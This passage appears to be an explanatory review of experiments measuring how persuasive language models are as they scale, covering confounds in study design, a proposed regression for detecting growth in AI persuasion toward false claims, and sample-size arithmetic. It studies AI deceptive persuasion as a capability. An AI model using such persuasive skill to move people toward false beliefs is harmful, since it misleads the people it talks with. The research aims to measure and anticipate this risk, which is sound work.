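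In the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same question about conversations. They measured scale by the computation used to train a model, which depends on its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. The largest model took about 64,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in computation made conversations 1.59 points more persuasive (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

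This figure is lower than the 2.9 points for single messages, but the two aren't directly comparable, because this one is per tenfold increase in computation and the other is per tenfold increase in parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the computation to train on the same text, and a hundred times if the amount of text also grows tenfold. In the second case, 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters would be 1.45 points per tenfold increase in computation.

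The result also depends on which models are included. A tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points among models the researchers trained for conversation themselves, but only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies trained using their own methods. Scale may matter for these models too, but differences in how companies train them make it hard to tell.

Those differences can outweigh scale. The study included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. On the study's trend line, a gain of 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much computation:

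*10^(3.5 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160*

The researchers' own persuasion training raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A forecast based only on how much computation developers will use could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared more recent generations of models. The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. The second, in November 2025, had 6,157 and replaced most of the models. Chatbots argued about whether to raise the US minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college tuition fees. The researchers measured how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side than in a control group, most of whom had watched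 an unrelated video.

The August figures in the table are simple averages of the results for the two issues, and the November figures are the researchers' pooled estimates.

| Developer | August 2025 (pp) | November 2025 (pp) | Change | Change relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 19.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 18.7 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 15.4 | GPT-5: 15.6 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
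| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 17.5 | Gemini 3: 14.7 | −2.8 | +1.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 15.8 | Grok 4: 11.8 | −4.0 | 0 |

Grok 4 took part in both experiments, and its effect fell by 4 points, probably because the experiment had changed. In August, the chatbots argued for lower tuition fees and against a higher minimum wage, whatever the participant thought. In November, they argued against each participant's starting view. If this change lowered every model's effect by about 4 points, the newer models from the other three companies were all more persuasive than the ones they replaced, even though their raw effects were level or lower.

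This is weak evidence of growth. The changes relative to Grok 4 have a margin of error of about 4 points, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. They all depend on the same two Grok results, so if Grok did badly by chance in November, all three companies would seem to have improved. The new design may also have suited some models better than others.

The apparent growth also depends on how the researchers instructed the models. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the facts-and-evidence instructions that had worked best in the 2025 UK study. With the plain instruction, OpenAI's lead over Grok 4 grew from 2.3 points with GPT-4.1 to 10.0 with GPT-5. With the facts-and-evidence instructions, OpenAI's models trailed Grok 4 by almost the same amount both times, 2.9 points and then 2.7.

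Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They note that the August models beat a human campaign video on immigration, by 20.3 points to 13.5, whereas an earlier study with Claude 3.5 found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising. This compares different studies, so it has the same weakness as the raw changes in the table.

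The 2026 UK study tested six models released between 2024 and 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the most persuasive, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Opus 4.1, released in 2025, ranked above GPT-5.4, released in 2026, so a model's developer seems to have mattered at least as much as its age.

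Even that ranking may partly reflect the instructions. The UK researchers told every model to use facts and evidence. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead of GPT-5 with those instructions (20.3 points to 11.0), but GPT-5 was ahead with the plain instruction (20.4 to 17.4). If newer OpenAI models respond the same way, the UK study would underestimate how persuasive they can be.

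### How a change in design can look like a trend

Suppose that researchers in 2024 show people a message written by an old model and find an effect of 7 points. In 2026, another team has people talk with a new model and finds an effect of 13 points. Some of the increase may come from using a conversation instead of a single message, rather than from the newer model being more persuasive.

Suppose one team tests an older model with a message, and a second team tests a newer model in conversation and finds an effect 6 points larger. The 2025 UK study found that a conversation was about 3 points more persuasive than a message from the same model, so the format would account for about half of the difference. If the second team also told its model to use facts and evidence, while the first told its model only to be persuasive, that instruction would account for another 2.3 points, its average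 effect in the UK study. That leaves about 0.7 points for the newer model.

This calculation assumes that the effects add up. They might multiply instead. Conversation was about 46% more persuasive than a message, and the facts-and-evidence instructions were 27% more persuasive than the basic ones:

*7 × 1.46 × 1.27 ≈ 13*

In that case, the format and the instructions explain the whole difference, and the new model is no more persuasive than the old one.

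Many other choices can change a result more than a tenfold increase in scale does. The figures below come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| What changes | Difference in the effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| The political issue (standard deviation across issues) | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
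| A different version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Limiting the AI to human length and speed | 4.2 |

A study that tests only one issue could also find a noticeably steeper or flatter trend than it would have found with another. In the 2024 study of single messages, persuasiveness rose more with model size on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action, where all of the effects were small.

Differences between participants also affect the measured effect. Chen and colleagues had planned to show some people a human campaign video against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank. They instead used a result of 9.7 points from an earlier study. When they reweighted it to match the new participants, it fell to 5.9, even though the video was the same and both groups came from the same recruitment website.

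Changing the control group between studies can also create an apparent trend. If an AI moves opinions by 10 points and a one-sided leaflet moves them by 4, the AI's effect is 10 points compared with a neutral chat and 6 compared with the leaflet. A research team that switched from leaflets to neutral chats between two studies would measure a 4-point increase even if it tested the same model in both.

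Message length is harder to classify because whether to control for it depends on the research question. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August and 757 in November, although participants wrote 68 words both times. A new model's longer messages should count when estimating how persuasive it will be for ordinary users. But researchers testing whether it argues better need to hold length constant, because an old model might do just as well if it wrote more.

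The average effect was 9.4 points in the 2025 UK study and about 13 in the 2026 one, but differences between the studies could explain most of that gap, and perhaps all of it. The 2025 average included some very small models and eight different sets of instructions, while the 2026 study used only leading commercial models and the best instructions. The newer version of GPT-4o had already reached 11.8 points in 2025, averaged across all the instructions. The 2026 conversations were also longer, and debaters had chosen the topics because they expected to argue them well.

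Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing old and new models at the same time and assigning participants to them at random. If they can't, they can include the same model in every study, as Chen and colleagues did with Grok 4. An openly available model is the safest choice because researchers can keep an exact copy. A company may update or withdraw a commercial model, and models with the same name can perform quite differently, as the two versions of GPT-4o did.

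### Testing whether deception is growing

To find out whether newer models are also better at making people believe false things, researchers would need to have several models argue for the same set of true and false claims and measure how far people move towards each claim. They could then fit this equation:

*shift = a + b × C + d × F + g × (C × F)*

Here *C* is the logarithm (base 10) of a model's capability compared with the weakest model in the study. If training computation is the measure, *C* is 0 for the weakest model, 1 for a model with ten times as much and 2 for one with a hundred times as much. *F* is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. The other letters are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data:

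- *a* is the weakest model's effect when it argues for true claims.
- *b* is the growth in the effect for true claims with each tenfold increase in capability.
- *d* is the difference between false and true claims for the weakest model.
- *g* is the extra growth for false claims.

Persuasion towards false claims therefore grows by *b + g* with each tenfold increase in capability. In an invented example, the weakest model moves belief by 10 points for true claims and 6 for false ones, so *a* is 10 and *d* is −4. If *b* is 1.5, a model with a hundred times the capability moves belief by 13 points for true claims and 9 + 2*g* points for false ones.

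| Value of *g* | New model, true claims | New model, false claims | Truth advantage (was 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 0 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| −1 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| −2 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

A positive *g* means that the truth advantage is shrinking, so the model's persuasiveness depends less on arguing for the truth, while a negative *g* means that the advantage is growing. But *g* alone doesn't show whether people are becoming easier to deceive. When *g* is 0, the truth advantage stays the same, yet the new model's effect on belief in false claims is 9 points, up from 6 for the old model. Even when *g* is −1, the new model is slightly better at deceiving people than the old one.

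A rise for both kinds of claim matters because the benefits and the harms may go to different people. A chatbot that has become better at explaining vaccines doesn't help someone whom a scammer's chatbot talks into a bad investment, or an engineer who wrongly accepts a model's assurance that its code is safe. Researchers should therefore report *b + g* as well as *g*. If a paper reported only "no significant interaction", readers could think that deception hadn't increased when it had increased by half.

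The true and false claims need to be similar in other ways. If people already believe most of the true claims, they have less room to move towards them, and this ceiling effect could make *g* look positive. Researchers could choose unfamiliar claims that people rate near the middle of the scale. They would also need a control group for every claim and a rule for handling a model's refusal to argue for a false one. If newer models refuse more often, excluding refusals measures how persuasive they are when they do argue, while including refusals measures their overall effect on people.

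The experiment also needs many models, because capability varies between models rather than between participants. A study with thousands of people but only two models can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other differences between the models.

None of the human experiments described so far meets these conditions. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments on reasoning questions and GPT-5 in the fourth, but they also changed the questions and the participants. The paid quiz study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 on both right and wrong answers, but again with partly different questions.

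### How many participants a trend needs

Small trends take large experiments to detect. For a comparison between two groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²*

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its "power"). Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, and researchers want to detect the 1.6-point gain from a tenfold increase in scale:

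*n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 1.6² ≈ 3,800 people per group*

If 40% of each model's effect survives after a month, the difference between the models shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.64. The number of people needed to test whether the newer model is still ahead is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it rises more than sixfold, to about 24,000 per group.

Adjusting for people's first ratings removes much of the variation in their final ratings, so both comparisons need fewer people. If the correlation between first and final ratings is *r*, the adjusted experiment needs (1 − *r*²) times as many people. With a correlation of 0.8, this is 36%, or about 1,400 people per group to detect the immediate difference and 8,600 to detect the later one.

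The reduction in sample size would probably be smaller at follow-up, because people's opinions also change for other reasons over a month. If the correlation fell to 0.7, the researchers would need follow-up answers from about 12,200 people per group. If 69% returned, as in the 2026 UK study, they would have to recruit about 17,700 per group initially.

In the 2024 study of single messages, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet if Claude had 300 billion parameters, as Hackenburg and colleagues assumed, their trend line predicts a gap of about 4.7 points (1.26 × ln(300 ÷ 7)). The small model may have done unusually well, or the trend may level off among the largest models. The result doesn't show that the two models were equally persuasive, however, because the study averaged fewer than 1,100 people per model. With a standard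 deviation of 25 points, comparisons between groups of that size would often fail to detect a difference of less than 3 points.

Testing for growth in deception is even harder because it compares two differences, the old model's truth advantage and the new model's. Researchers need four groups, since each model must argue for both true and false claims, and each group adds random variation. Detecting a 1.6-point change in the truth advantage takes about 7,700 people per group, or 31,000 in total, before adjusting for participants' first ratings. Detecting a 0.8-point change takes about 122,000 in total.

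Comparing models that are further apart in capability requires fewer participants. If the truth advantage changes by 0.8 points with each tenfold increase in capability, it changes by 2.4 points between models a thousandfold apart. About 4,900 people would be enough to detect that change if the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.8. Researchers would still have to spread these people across many models and claims, and would probably need somewhat more of them because models and claims vary.

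### Language models as targets

Since people are expensive to recruit, some researchers use language models as simulated targets of persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), one model tried to change another's position on a claim, measured on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader either sent a single message or argued over three rounds.

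With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, DeepSeek-R1 produced the largest shift over three rounds, at 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Cheng and You conclude that larger models persuade better, but the pattern is uneven. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters produced a shift of 0.44 points, barely more than the 0.42 for one with 8 billion.

The results also depend heavily on the target. The next table compares DeepSeek-R1 with a much smaller Llama model over three rounds.

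| Simulated target | Shift by DeepSeek-R1 | Shift by Llama 3.2 3B | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.27 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.81 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The stronger model was more persuasive with every target, but its lead was four times as large with the first target as with the third. A researcher who used only the first target would therefore conclude that persuasion rises much more steeply with capability than one who used only the third. These results don't show which target is most like a person.

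The effect of conversation also varied by target model. Three rounds with DeepSeek-R1 produced 5.5 times the shift of a single message when the target was Llama, 1.5 times when it was Qwen, and 1.2 times when it was Mistral. In the 2025 UK study, people shifted about 1.4 to 1.5 times as far after a conversation as after a single message. Qwen's result is closest to the human one, but a single match could easily be a coincidence because the human and simulated experiments used different persuaders, topics and scales.

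Cheng and You checked their simulation with 45 people, who read 149 transcripts and assessed whether the target's changes of position were reasonable. This helps catch absurd behaviour, but it doesn't show that people would have moved by the same amount, because judging a change reasonable is different from changing your own mind.

A simulated persuasion score may not measure whether targets moved in the intended direction. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, gave nine models fictional identities and had them try to persuade one another about propaganda statements. The score, Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much a target's answers differ before and after it reads an argument, whether the target moves towards the persuader's position or away from it. Roy chose it because it ignores direction, but this means a model whose arguments often backfire could look highly persuasive.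 If newer models scored higher, we couldn't tell whether they had become more convincing or more likely to backfire.

Simulated targets are also a problem for measuring deception because a model's resistance to a false claim depends on its training data, which may include a correction that most people have never seen. Models also lack the fatigue, fear of seeming rude and financial risk that can affect how a person responds. Running thousands of simulated conversations would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove these differences.

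Simulations could still help researchers choose which models to test on people, if the simulations rank models in the same order as human experiments do. To check this, researchers would need to run the same models, claims and instructions on both simulated and human targets. But according to Cheng and You, Durmus and colleagues found in 2024 that models' scores for an argument's persuasiveness did not match human judgements well.
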